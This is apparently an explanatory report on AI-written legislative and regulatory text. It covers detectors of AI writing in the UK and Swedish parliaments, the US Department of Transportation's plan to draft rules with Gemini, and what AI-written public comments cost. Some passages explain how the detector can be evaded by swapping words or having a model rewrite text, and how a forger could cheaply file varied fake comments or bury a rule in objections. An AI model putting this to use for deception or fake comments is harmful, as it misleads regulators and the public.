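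Chatbots make these mistakes because a language model generates likely words, and a false citation can look as likely as a true one. Amendments are especially difficult because the model needs the current wording of the law being amended. Silva cites Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), who tested language models on 312 questions about German statutes. Without access to outside sources, the models got the right outcome about 40 per cent of the time, but never with correct legal reasoning. They often applied provisions that were no longer in force, and their answers rarely indicated any uncertainty.

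A well-designed tool can prevent many of these errors. Prior and colleagues tested models on questions that depended on amendments passed after the models' training. When a program supplied only the versions of the law in force on the relevant date, the share of answers that applied the right version rose from between 5 and 14 per cent to about 70 per cent, though someone still has to find the remaining errors.

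Silva cites a July 2026 Politico report that about 2,100 European Parliament staff, roughly a fifth of the total, regularly used general-purpose chatbots to write amendments, speeches and parliamentary questions. The problems included citations of laws that don't exist and an unusual rise in the number of amendments. The Parliament responded by building an internal platform with access to commercial models, which helps keep confidential drafts off outside servers, but members still don't have to disclose that AI wrote an amendment.

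Amendments, like fake comments, can be produced in bulk without a language model. In September 2015, Italian opposition senators submitted more than 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform in a single day, using a program that made tiny changes to a base text. The Senate's presidency rejected almost all of them, and staff sorted them in three working days with the help of software that groups similar texts.

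### How common AI-written parliamentary texts are

These cases are known because someone chose to talk about them. To estimate how much AI-written text parliaments produce without disclosing it, Suvanto and colleagues trained a text detector. They ran it on 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament, dated January 2021 to April 2026, and 13,565 motions (proposals by members) from the Swedish parliament, dated autumn 2021 to April 2026.

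Text detectors work in several ways. Some look for a watermark of the kind Finegold wanted, which works only if the company running the model adds one. Others compare the text with known human and AI writing, either by counting words and phrases or by using a neural network, whose workings are hard to inspect. Another method has a language model rewrite the text and measures how much it changes, since models tend to alter human writing more than AI writing.

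Suvanto and colleagues counted words and phrases so that anyone could see why the detector had flagged a text. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before the release of ChatGPT and had Gemini, Google's language model, summarise each one. A model then wrote a full text from each summary, as a busy politician might ask it to. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, and GPT-5 mini wrote half of the English ones. The researchers split these texts into paragraphs and trained the detector on most of them.

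The detector gives each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, a weight. The starting weight is

weight = (*a* − *h*) / (*a* + *h*)

where *a* is the number of times the word appears in the AI-written paragraphs and *h* the number of times it appears in the human ones. A word that appears 30 times in AI paragraphs and 10 times in human ones starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights. If the detector labels a human paragraph as AI-written, for example, the weights of the words in it go down. To judge a new text, the detector adds up the weights of all its words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more.

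One AI-written sentence about Britain's role in international discussions scored 13.6. "United Kingdom" counted towards AI, since people more often write "UK". The score was still 8.8 after the researchers changed it to "UK", and 2.9 after they also replaced several other words with synonyms. A commercial "humanizer" tool barely changed the score. Gemini brought it just below zero when asked to make the text more human-like, but the result was much shorter. So the detector still works when a few words are changed, though a determined author may be able to evade it.

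The detector correctly classified 95 per cent of English paragraphs and 97 per cent of Swedish paragraphs that were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3 per cent in Swedish. These false-positive rates would be far too high for finding a rare kind of text, so Suvanto and colleagues first applied the detector to whole texts, which give it more words to analyse. They then checked paragraphs separately, with a stricter threshold.

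| Parliament and period | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| UK, 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% |
| UK, 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% |
| UK, 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| Sweden, 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| Sweden, 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| Sweden, 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
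| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

### Whole texts

The texts in the first row for each country predate ChatGPT, so any that the detector flagged are mistakes. The 0.13 per cent for the UK and 0.03 per cent for Sweden each represent a single text.

The Swedish results are good evidence that AI writing has increased. The rate rose in every session, reaching 6.5 per cent of motions in the latest one. That is probably about 175 texts, far more than the detector's mistakes on older motions would explain.

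The evidence for the UK is much weaker. The rate hardly changed until the end of 2025, and the jump to 2.1 per cent is based on only four months of statements. Given how many statements Parliament publishes in a year, the detector probably flagged fewer than ten in those months. A few officials who started using a chatbot in January could account for all of them, and so might a change in house style that happened to resemble AI writing.

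The detector may also have missed more AI-written text in the early years. Suvanto and colleagues trained it on the output of recent models, and politicians in 2023 were using older ones that wrote somewhat differently. If so, AI use began earlier than the table suggests and rose less steeply.

### Why the paragraph figures are higher and less certain

A text can score as human overall even if it contains an AI-written paragraph, because the other paragraphs outweigh it. Checking each paragraph separately finds some of these mixed texts, which is one reason the rates in the last column are higher.

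The other reason is that each paragraph gives the detector another chance to make a mistake, and it has fewer words to go on. If it wrongly flags a share *q* of human paragraphs, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that it flags at least one paragraph in a human text with *n* paragraphs is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The average UK statement has about 12 paragraphs. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of human-written paragraphs, it would still flag about 2.4 per cent of human-written statements, close to the actual rate for 2021.

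To limit such mistakes, Suvanto and colleagues ignored paragraphs of fewer than 30 words and counted only those with scores well away from zero. The UK rate still rose from 2.35 per cent in 2021 to 3.51 per cent in 2022. AI can't explain much of that rise, because ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. The cause may be chance, or a change in the subjects and style of the statements. The false positive rate for 2026 could therefore also differ from the rate for 2021.

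The formula used earlier for federal comments gives a rough correction for false positives. If the detector catches every AI-written paragraph, the share of UK statements from early 2026 containing one is about 13 per cent with the 2021 false positive rate and about 12 per cent with the 2022 rate. For the latest Swedish session, the share is about 8.5 per cent. The true shares would be higher if the detector missed some paragraphs, and lower if its false positives have become more common.

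General-purpose detectors often perform much worse than those built for a single kind of document, and some research suggests that detectors are more likely to wrongly flag writing by people who are neurodivergent or working in a second language. A member of parliament who grew up speaking another language might therefore be falsely accused more often than her colleagues. Silva opposes any use of detectors in legislatures, partly because he considers them unreliable and partly because they would make advisers treat members as suspects.

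### No disclosures, and no way to tell drafting from editing

Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot", "AI" and "language model", and read every text that contained one. None disclosed that its author had used AI. The search terms they list are English, so the search could have missed a disclosure that used only *språkmodell* ("language model" in Swedish). Suvanto and colleagues call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of official guidelines, which seems too harsh because, as they acknowledge, none of those guidelines is binding.

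It is also unclear what each author would have had to disclose. The detector was trained on paragraphs that were either wholly human or wholly AI-written, and it classifies every text as one or the other. Suppose a Swedish member writes a motion on rural bus services herself and asks a chatbot to tidy the language. The result may contain enough of the words that chatbots often use for the detector to flag it, although every argument is hers. Another member might give a chatbot one line, get a whole motion back and rewrite it until the detector classifies it as human. Suvanto and colleagues accept that AI may have heavily edited a flagged text rather than written it, and they did not try to measure how much of any text AI wrote.

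Silva proposes that legislators declare whether they used AI to write the legal text or only for lesser tasks, such as research or spell-checking. Only the author can supply that information. Even if a detector had flagged the Porto Alegre ordinance, which the council's drafters had partly rewritten, it could not have shown that Rosário wanted the ban and ChatGPT suggested the 30 days.

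## The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation has planned to use Google's Gemini routinely to draft federal rules on matters such as air safety, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Gemini could draft a regulation. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest, according to ProPublica, the news organisation that disclosed the plan on 26 January 2026. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a rule that Gemini drafted and the department published.

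### The demonstration and the targets

The presenter asked the audience for a subject the department might need a rule on, then typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, which people would have to obey. Most of the rest of a notice is the preamble, where the agency explains its reasons. An employee remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

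Three attendees said the presenter didn't seem very worried that Gemini might invent facts, since staff would check its drafts. One employee concluded that the job would become proofreading.

In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting of its leaders that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, so generating the text would take up very little of that time. The 30 days didn't cover the comment period or the final rule. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We're flooding the zone" and "We want good enough," adding that the department didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones.

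ProPublica relied on department records and interviews with six employees. Its evidence for the targets is fairly good because it saw the meeting notes, but it has thinner evidence that the department had started drafting rules with AI. One employee who had been briefed on the matter said the department had used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Zerzan called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules", but two administration technology officials doubted its claim to be leading the way. One of them called it "very much a marketing thing".

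Employees objected that rule writers need to know the subject, the statutes, the existing regulations and the case law, and that a mistake could injure or kill someone. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, a former acting head of AI at the department who left before the plan was under way, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. The department would also have fewer people to catch mistakes, because it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

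### What the department has said since

The department did not answer ProPublica's questions. In July 2026 its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, told a conference that AI was making the department's rulemaking "faster, more effective", according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). His example was digesting and answering tens of thousands of comments, rather than drafting rules.

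An AI policy from the Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a "final DOT action document". This prohibits publishing a final rule that nobody has checked, but "final" may exclude proposed rules, and the policy doesn't specify how thorough the check must be. Under the policy, the department will destroy prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first move any official records to another system. The policy is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective date is still listed as "JULY XX, 2026".

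### What a rule needs besides prose

Suppose the department asked Gemini to draft a rule requiring longer rest breaks for truck drivers. Gemini could quickly produce a readable explanation of why tired drivers are dangerous. The department would also need a statute authorizing it to regulate breaks, evidence that longer breaks prevent crashes, an estimate of the cost, and regulatory text specifying exactly who must rest and when.

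Gemini can instantly calculate what the rule would cost, but somebody has to find out how long drivers rest now. If 500,000 drivers each lose 15 minutes a day, 250 days a year, and their time is worth $40 an hour, the rule costs $1.25 billion a year. If four-fifths of them already take breaks that long, it costs $250 million.

A rule's cost could also change the procedure for issuing it. Under the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule that costs the economy at least $100 million a year is "economically significant", and one that costs at least $500 million is "high-impact". The department's extra procedures for these rules include a further public notice and formal hearings.

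When researching legal authority, a model can find and summarise statutes and cases, but it may rely on provisions no longer in force, as the models tested on German law did. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) proposes that agencies use a model only where checking its work takes less effort than doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a draft describes one court decision correctly, but she would have to do most of the research herself to check whether the rule is consistent with every relevant decision.

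Summaries of comments are hard to check because finding out what a model missed means reading the comments. Ascher suggests testing the model on old dockets that staff have already analysed, or checking its summary against a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant.

The department's software may not identify the points in comments that the department has to answer. The department uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that labels each commenter as for, against or neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Agencies don't decide rules by counting supporters, so this label is of little legal use. A driver might support longer breaks but point out that there is nowhere legal to park on his route. A tool that recorded only his support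 would miss the parking problem, which the department has to answer.

Answering comments also requires decisions. When the Department of Transportation proposed its new procedures, one commenter asked it to publish the complaints it uses to justify rules, and to stop relying on complaints it was still investigating. The department agreed to publish the complaints, or a summary if there were too many, but refused to stop relying on open complaints because commenters could now challenge them. A model could have written that explanation in seconds, but only after someone had decided which request to accept. It could also have suggested the decision, as ChatGPT suggested the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre, but an official would still have needed a reason to agree.

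### The case for faster drafting

Complex rules take months or years to write, and people can die because of the delay. If a safety rule would prevent 40 deaths a year, finishing it six months earlier prevents about 20 more. Critics who count the deaths a mistaken rule might cause should also count deaths from delay. An agency that has lost many of its lawyers and experts also has more reason to want help.

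Even before AI, people did not read and weigh every comment carefully. In GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. According to an article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, agencies largely settle a rule before they take comments, then use the final version to protect it from lawsuits. If so, a model that summarises comments often replaces a contractor rather than an expert official.

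Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact and one of the plan's most persistent critics, still thinks models can be useful for reviewing research, setting out competing views and looking for weaknesses in a proposal. He points out that most of the risks are familiar, because senior officials have always had to supervise fallible junior staff. He objects to automating nearly all of the work because staff can't properly review text they don't have time to read.

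Even "good enough" is partly defensible, since an agency has to stop polishing a rule at some point. It is less clear how much time Gemini could save. The Department of Transportation proposed its new procedures on 16 May 2025, took comments for a month, and published the final rule on 27 April 2026, more than ten months after the comment period closed. It received 18 comments, most of them supportive, so reading them and drafting replies can't have taken most of that time. Internal review, unresolved decisions or waiting probably did, and a faster first draft would not have removed them. This was only one rule, though, and it wasn't urgent.

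### What an error could cost in court

Ascher sets out several ways in which the Supreme Court has said a rule can be arbitrary. The agency may have relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or given an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. An invented study could leave the agency with an explanation that its evidence doesn't support. If a model's summary omitted a serious objection, the agency might ignore an important aspect of the problem, which is roughly what went wrong for EPA in the ozone case.

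A rough calculation shows when a fast draft is worth this risk. Let *s* be the time it saves, *r* the time needed to redo a rule that a court strikes down, and *p* the increase in the chance of that happening. The agency saves time on average only if

*s* > *p* × *r*

If Gemini saves three months and redoing a rule takes two years, the plan stops saving time once it raises the chance of losing in court by 12.5 percentage points. Nobody has measured that increase. Careful checking could keep it small, but would also reduce the time saved. The calculation leaves out any harm that a mistaken rule does before a court stops it.

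The closest example so far involves grants rather than a rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued notices restricting teenage pregnancy prevention grants to programmes that promote abstinence. Judge Christopher Cooper paused the change, according to The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*. He wrote that the notices cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He suspected AI use but did not find that HHS had used it. He also criticised HHS for requiring abstinence programmes everywhere without explanation or evidence, so the notices might have failed even with accurate citations. His order was preliminary, but he thought the challengers would probably succeed in showing that HHS had acted arbitrarily.

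In May 2026 another court ruled on a decision by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, to cancel more than 1,400 humanities grants. DOGE staff had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government argued that the answers had only provided context for its decisions. The court rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

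That ruling concerned free speech and equal protection, so it doesn't settle whether a model may draft a rule. But it suggests that an agency couldn't blame Gemini for the reasoning in a rule it adopted. The prompts were also important evidence of what DOGE intended. Unless the Department of Transportation's staff save their prompts as official records, similar evidence will disappear after a week. On Zerzan's 30-day timetable, the department could delete the first week's prompts before a senior lawyer read the draft. Ascher recommends that anyone reviewing a model's draft should see the prompts, because a leading question can produce the answer an official wants.

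It is less clear whether a court would object to AI drafting if the rule contained no errors. Ascher argues that an agency can't meet its duty to consider the evidence by merely proofreading a model's output, but he acknowledges that no court has tested this argument. He also claims that the department plans to let models do "the deciding", which goes further than the reporting. As support, he cites a Federal Transit Administration cybersecurity official's prediction that people will end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", but the official was talking about the department's adoption of AI in general.

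Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, told GovExec that courts may struggle to review the work of a "black box", a system whose steps nobody can follow. Her concern applies more to software that decides which comments matter than to a paragraph that an official has checked and agreed with, because a court can judge the reasons in that paragraph regardless of who wrote it. Another article on Notice & Comment argues that courts would at least need to know how a model was trained, and that federal purchasing rules make this information hard to get.

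No one seems to have sued over a rule on the ground that AI drafted it. One obstacle is that outsiders don't know which rules AI drafted, and finding out can be hard. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a 2025 lawsuit over unanswered requests for records about AI in rulemaking. During the comment period, commenters could ask an agency about its use of AI, and Ascher thinks the agency would probably have to give a reasoned reply.

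### Choosing rules to repeal

The administration wants to repeal many rules as well as write new ones. Under a presidential order, the Department of Transportation must identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation.

In 2025, DOGE proposed a more ambitious plan to use AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, and claimed this would save "93% of Man Hours", according to Notice & Comment. According to a leaked presentation, AI would draft all the documents for lawyers to edit. There is no sign that repeals on that scale took place by the deadline.

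A related tool, SweetREX, was still in development in August 2025. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes SweetREX, says the tool could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule. Each agency would decide how much human oversight to require. According to Ascher, the Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts documents.

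These tools go beyond drafting and help choose what the government will do. An agency must also keep an open mind about public comments, which could be hard to demonstrate if it used the same program to pick a rule for repeal and to write replies to the rule's defenders. White House officials did not tell ProPublica whether other agencies would adopt the Transportation plan.

### Traces of AI in US and Chinese documents

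Outsiders can also look for AI writing in what governments publish. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) covers 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese sources, dating from 2021, before ChatGPT, and from 2024 to 25 April 2026. Pangram, a commercial text detector whose maker helped fund the study, divided each document into sections and estimated what share of the document AI had written.

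| Source | Documents, all years | Documents, 2026 | Average share flagged, 2026 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper | 329 | 100 | 14% (9–21) |
| Chinese internet regulator | 400 | 100 | 13% (7–19) |
| Chinese science ministry briefings | 338 | 42 | 11% (2–21) |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 335 | 35 | 10% (4–17) |
| News from DARPA, US defence research agency | 217 | 13 | 8% (0–20) |
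| Chinese policy commentary | 400 | 100 | 1% (0–2) |
| Chinese State Council documents | 185 | 19 | 1% (0–2) |
| US Federal Register | 386 | 86 | 1% (0–3) |
| Chinese ministry documents | 365 | 65 | 0% (0–1) |
| White House science office news | 113 | 5 | 0% (0–0) |

In 2021, every source scored 1 per cent or less. By 2026, the first four sources in the table showed a statistically significant amount of AI writing.

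Atkinson and O'Bryan slightly overstate their result when they say that the Federal Register documents show "no signal at all". The detector flagged about half of one notice, in which HHS reorganised its information office, though this could easily be a mistake. That notice alone brings the average flagged share across the 86 documents from 2026 to 0.6 per cent, which rounds to the 1 per cent in the table.

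They also suggest that AI writing appears closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. But their collection from the internet regulator mixes binding rules with news and commentary, and the heavily flagged example they print is a commentary. The State Council and ministry documents, which are closer to formal rules, scored about as low as the Federal Register. In both countries, the detector found more AI writing in articles and news than in official instruments.

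The study can't show whether the Department of Transportation has used Gemini to draft rules. Atkinson and O'Bryan searched the Federal Register for documents that mentioned AI or related terms, so their search would normally have missed a rule on rest breaks. The 86 documents from 2026 came from across the government and included notices as well as rules. Even if AI had written one in every 100 such documents, a random sample of 86 would include none about 42 per cent of the time.

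The collection also ended only three months after ProPublica disclosed the plan, when the aviation rule that AI had reportedly drafted might still have been unpublished. Atkinson and O'Bryan cut off documents after 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 from the Federal Register. A long rule's binding text usually appears at the end.

A more direct test would be to run an AI detector on every rule the department has proposed since December 2025 and compare the results with those for its rules from before ChatGPT. The detector might still miss drafts that staff had heavily rewritten. Gemini's original drafts would be better evidence, if someone at the department saved them within seven days.

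## What political drafting costs with and without a language model

The Department of Transportation measures the benefit of a language model in staff time. For example, the department allows 20 minutes for a draft rule. An outside campaign can measure the benefit in dollars. A current model writes a 200-word comment for about a third of a cent. The broadband industry paid about 49 cents for each fake comment in 2017, but that mainly bought names, claims of consent and delivery, so the difference in price isn't a saving.

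### The price of the text

Developers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A 200-word comment is about 270 tokens, and a prompt with instructions and a few facts might be 300. The cost of one comment is then

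(300 × $2 + 270 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0033

At that price, 20,000 comments cost $66, and 8.5 million cost about $28,000. Anthropic halves the price for customers who can wait for the results. Its most expensive current model, Claude Fable 5.1, would cost five times as much as Sonnet, or $330 for 20,000 comments.

Including 25,000 tokens of a proposed rule in the prompt adds 5 cents per comment, or $1,000 for 20,000 comments. Storing the rule for reuse reduces the added cost to about $100. A model that reasons at length before it answers also costs more to use because it produces more tokens. With ten times as much output, the original 20,000 comments would cost about $550.

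Checking the comments can easily cost more than writing them. Someone who earns $30 an hour and glances at each comment for ten seconds adds 8 cents to its cost, 25 times the price of the text. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when it is still cheaper to have a person check a model's drafts than write everything herself. Let *w* be her hourly wage, *L* the number of texts she can write in an hour, *a* how many times faster she can check a draft than write one, *c* the model's charge per draft, and *p* the share of drafts she can use. The model saves money if

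(*w* / (*a* × *L*) + *c*) / *p* < *w* / *L*

Because *c* is so small, this is nearly the same as *a* > 1/*p*. If she checks drafts five times as fast as she writes, the model saves money as long as she can use slightly more than one draft in five. Weiss kept 48 per cent of the GPT-2 comments he read in 2019, so even then a model would have saved money for anyone who could check a comment a little more than twice as fast as they could write one.

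Musser estimated that a reliable language model could cut the cost of producing text by up to 70 per cent. His estimate is for short propaganda posts on social media and uses wages from news reports about Russian operations, so it may not apply to comments on regulations. He also warned that writing may cost propagandists less than other tasks, such as maintaining fake accounts.

### What the industry's 49 cents bought

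The 49-cent figure is the campaign's $4.2 million divided by its 8.5 million comments. The campaign also produced half a million fake letters to Congress, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. If the same budget also paid for the letters, the average falls to about 47 cents a message.

The 49 cents is not the price of recruiting a genuine supporter either, because the industry ordered recruitment and mostly got copied names.

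A language model would not have made the campaign cheaper, because the text already cost almost nothing. The template that Jeff Kao found produced 1.3 million comments. If a copywriter spent a day on it and charged $500, the text cost about 0.04 cents per comment. Generating the same number with Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $4,300, more than eight times as much. Using it for all 8.5 million comments would have added less than 1 per cent to the campaign's budget.

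### Variety, tailoring and technical content

If a model costs more than a template, its advantage must be in the text it produces. It plausibly lowers the price mainly of text that varies, suits a particular reader or sounds expert.

A person who earns $30 an hour and writes four comments an hour costs $7.50 per comment, so 1.3 million individually written comments would cost nearly $10 million. A language model can write that many for $4,300.

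But a model's comments may vary less than people's. With a basic prompt, the models that Spangher and colleagues tested used only 47 to 60 per cent of the ways of framing an argument that people had used on the same rule. Variety also matters less in comments to an agency, which can answer a repeated argument once, than in letters to a legislator whose staff discount form letters.

Tailoring messages is just as cheap, but its benefits are less certain. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) found three studies that measured whether targeted messages from a model changed people's attitudes more than untargeted ones. None found a significant difference, but officials may respond differently from the public.

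CiviClick (2026) cites research on staff in Congress by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices. Ninety-one per cent said information about a policy's effect on their district would help them advise their boss, but only 9 per cent said they often received it. For personal stories, the figures were 79 and 18 per cent. CiviClick sells software for collecting such stories, so it has an interest in this finding. If the finding is right, staff lack local facts, which somebody still has to collect.

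An 8,000-word technical comment, about 16 pages, costs 11 cents to generate with a language model. Giving the model five research papers to draw on might add $1.25. A specialist who charges $100 an hour and takes a week to draft the same comment would cost $4,000.

But if the haulage association wants to show how often drivers can't find parking, interviewing 400 of them for ten minutes each takes 67 hours, or about $2,000 at $30 an hour, not counting the time needed to reach them. Someone also has to check that the draft supports the association's case. Spangher and colleagues report that their models produced arguments for both sides of the same point 18 per cent of the time.

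### The parts of a campaign

Writing is only one part of political work. A language model can help with every other part, but it lowers the cost of most of them only slightly.

| Part of the work | What a model can do | What still costs money |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | Suggest options and likely objections | Finding out what the client or members want |
| Finding arguments | Summarise the proposal, suggest points | Gathering new facts, checking the model's |
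| Drafting | Nearly all of it | Reading and approving the text |
| Recruiting senders | Write the appeals | Contact lists, advertising, text messages |
| Delivery | Fill in forms | Platform fees, printing and postage |
| Access to officials | Prepare briefing notes | Lobbyists' time and contacts |
| Follow-up | Write reports, summarise voting records | Meetings, answers to officials' questions |

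Some products already automate several of these steps. In July 2026 the advocacy platform Quorum released a tool that turns a press release or a link to a bill into a complete letter-writing campaign within minutes. Quorum says the client's staff must approve everything before it goes live. CiviClick sells a tool that writes weekly reports to clients and analyses the voting history of each legislator a campaign targets, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs*.

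CiviClick's Chazz Clevinger also says that a client's budget may cover an advocacy platform, a texting tool, voter data and advertising, on top of a retainer, the regular fee for a public affairs firm's services. If a campaign spends $2,000 of a $50,000 budget on writing, free text would save it at most 4 per cent.

### Finding and reaching supporters

Clevinger says CiviClick approached more than half a million people in Southern California to get about 20,000 messages, or about 25 people for each message. Neither he nor Matt Klink, who ran the campaign, has disclosed what this cost, but other companies' prices give some idea.

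Action Network's *Plans*, a price list for campaign groups, quotes $2.50 per thousand emails and $20 per thousand text messages, plus telecom fees. At those rates, emailing 500,000 people once costs $1,250, and texting them once costs $10,000 before telecom fees. These figures assume the campaign already has everyone's contact details and approaches each person only once. Clevinger called the work "grueling", which suggests that one email per person was not enough.

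A campaign without a list of supporters must pay for people's attention. The petition platform Civic Shout gives organisations $2.25 in advertising credit for each signature they collect, according to *How one cause earned $508,770 in free Civic Shout ad credits* (Cederberg, 2026). That figure is a rough guide to the price of a supporter, since credit that organisations can spend only on the platform is probably worth less than cash.

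Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot, and 55 people did. Recruiting each person cost $3.63, while the model's side of the conversation cost about 5 cents. Paying participants $1 each reduced the total cost per conversation from $3.68 to $2.64. Even then, fewer than 1 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement wrote more than one message to the chatbot.

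Chen and colleagues also estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. That comparison depends heavily on their assumption that advertisements seen in ordinary life would have 1 per cent of the effect measured in their survey experiments, while chatbots would keep their full effect. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14 per cent, which would lower their cost to about $7 per voter persuaded, far less than the chatbot's.

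Once people have agreed to send a message, delivering it electronically is cheap. RallyCongress, a platform for writing to Congress and state legislatures, includes 10,000 messages a month in its subscription and charges a cent for each extra one, which is three times the cost of writing the message with the model. RallyCongress also prints and mails letters for $1 each, and *CivicMail.org Elevates Postcard Campaigns for Grassroots Advocacy* (2026) advertises postcards at $3.

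The table applies these prices to a campaign like the one in Southern California. The rows are alternatives or separate steps, so they don't add up to a budget.

| Expense | Unit price | Cost for 20,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with Sonnet 5.5 | $0.0033 a comment | $66 |
| One email to 500,000 people | $2.50 per thousand | $1,250 |
| One text message to 500,000 people | $20 per thousand, plus fees | $10,000 |
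| Recruiting through petitions | $2.25 in credit per signature | $45,000 |
| Recruiting through Meta advertisements | $3.63 a person | $72,600 |
| Electronic delivery | 1 cent each after the first 10,000 | $100 |
| Printed letters | $1 each | $20,000 |
| Postcards | $3 each | $60,000 |

Subscriptions are extra, and their prices vary widely. NationBuilder advertises advocacy tools from $34 a month. Software Advice's *VoterVoice* lists a starting price of $5,000 a year for that platform, and Software Advice's *One Click Politics 2026* lists $3,500 a month for One Click Politics. The platforms offer different services, so a higher price isn't necessarily a worse deal.

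A forger who already has a stolen list of names can avoid most of these costs. He doesn't need advertising, emails or text messages, and he can file comments on Regulations.gov for free. An honest campaign pays at least $1,250 to reach half a million people, while the forger pays $66 for 20,000 varied comments. Forgery was also cheap in 2017, but for just as little money he can now avoid the repeated wording that helped to expose it.

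### Access to officials

Lobbying firms usually negotiate their retainers privately, so published prices are hard to find. Suppose a firm charges $10,000 a month and its staff spend a fifth of their time drafting. A model that did all the drafting for free would save at most $2,000 a month, and the client would benefit only if the firm lowered its fee or used the saved time to do more for the client. The other $8,000 pays for work such as meeting officials, following negotiations and judging which board member might change her vote.

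Clevinger told Campaigns & Elections that advocacy campaigns fail mainly because they lack proper funding and planning. He has an obvious interest in persuading clients to spend more, but also in promoting his company's AI, and he still named Klink's fundraising as a major reason for the victory in Southern California.

### What it costs to read, check and answer

Comments also cost money to read. If a government employee costs $40 an hour, a minute of reading costs 67 cents, about 200 times the cost of writing the comment with the model. At one minute each, reading 20,000 emails takes 333 hours and costs about $13,300.

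Officials can also use models to reduce the cost of reading comments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse them, according to Spangher and colleagues. With a 300-token prompt and a 50-token answer for each comment, Sonnet 5.5 would sort 20,000 comments of 200 words by argument for about $33. Staff could then check a sample of 500, which would take 25 hours and cost $1,000 at three minutes per comment. But that sample could easily miss an important objection that only one person raised.

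Software helps much less with finding out whether people sent the comments submitted under their names. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) points out that federal agencies don't have to collect or verify commenters' identities. An agency can therefore avoid the expense of checking and accept the risk that some names are false. An office that wants to check has to contact the people named.

The South Coast district contacted 172 people and got five replies. At that rate, it would have to contact about 5,200 people to get 150 replies. If one call in five reached the right person and each attempt took five minutes, getting 150 answers by phone would take about 63 hours and cost $2,500. That is nearly 40 times the price of the 20,000 texts, but a regulator making a decision that affects 17 million people could afford it.

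The work of answering comments depends on how many different points they raise. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies responded to between 27 and 87 per cent of groups of similar comments, depending on the agency. Copies of one argument need only one answer, but a model can make many different points about a rule for very little money. If a comment made 46 points, as GPT-5 mini's typically did, and staff took 15 minutes to decide whether each was significant, that comment would take them more than 11 hours. A sender who wanted to delay a rule might do better to use a model this way than to have it write 20,000 short letters.

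### People who could never afford a lobbyist

The same low price helps people for whom writing was the main obstacle. At $300 an hour, two hours of a lawyer's work on his comment would have cost Ray, the retired truck driver, $600. He would probably have written nothing instead. The haulage company can also save $600 on its comment, but the saving won't affect whether it takes part.

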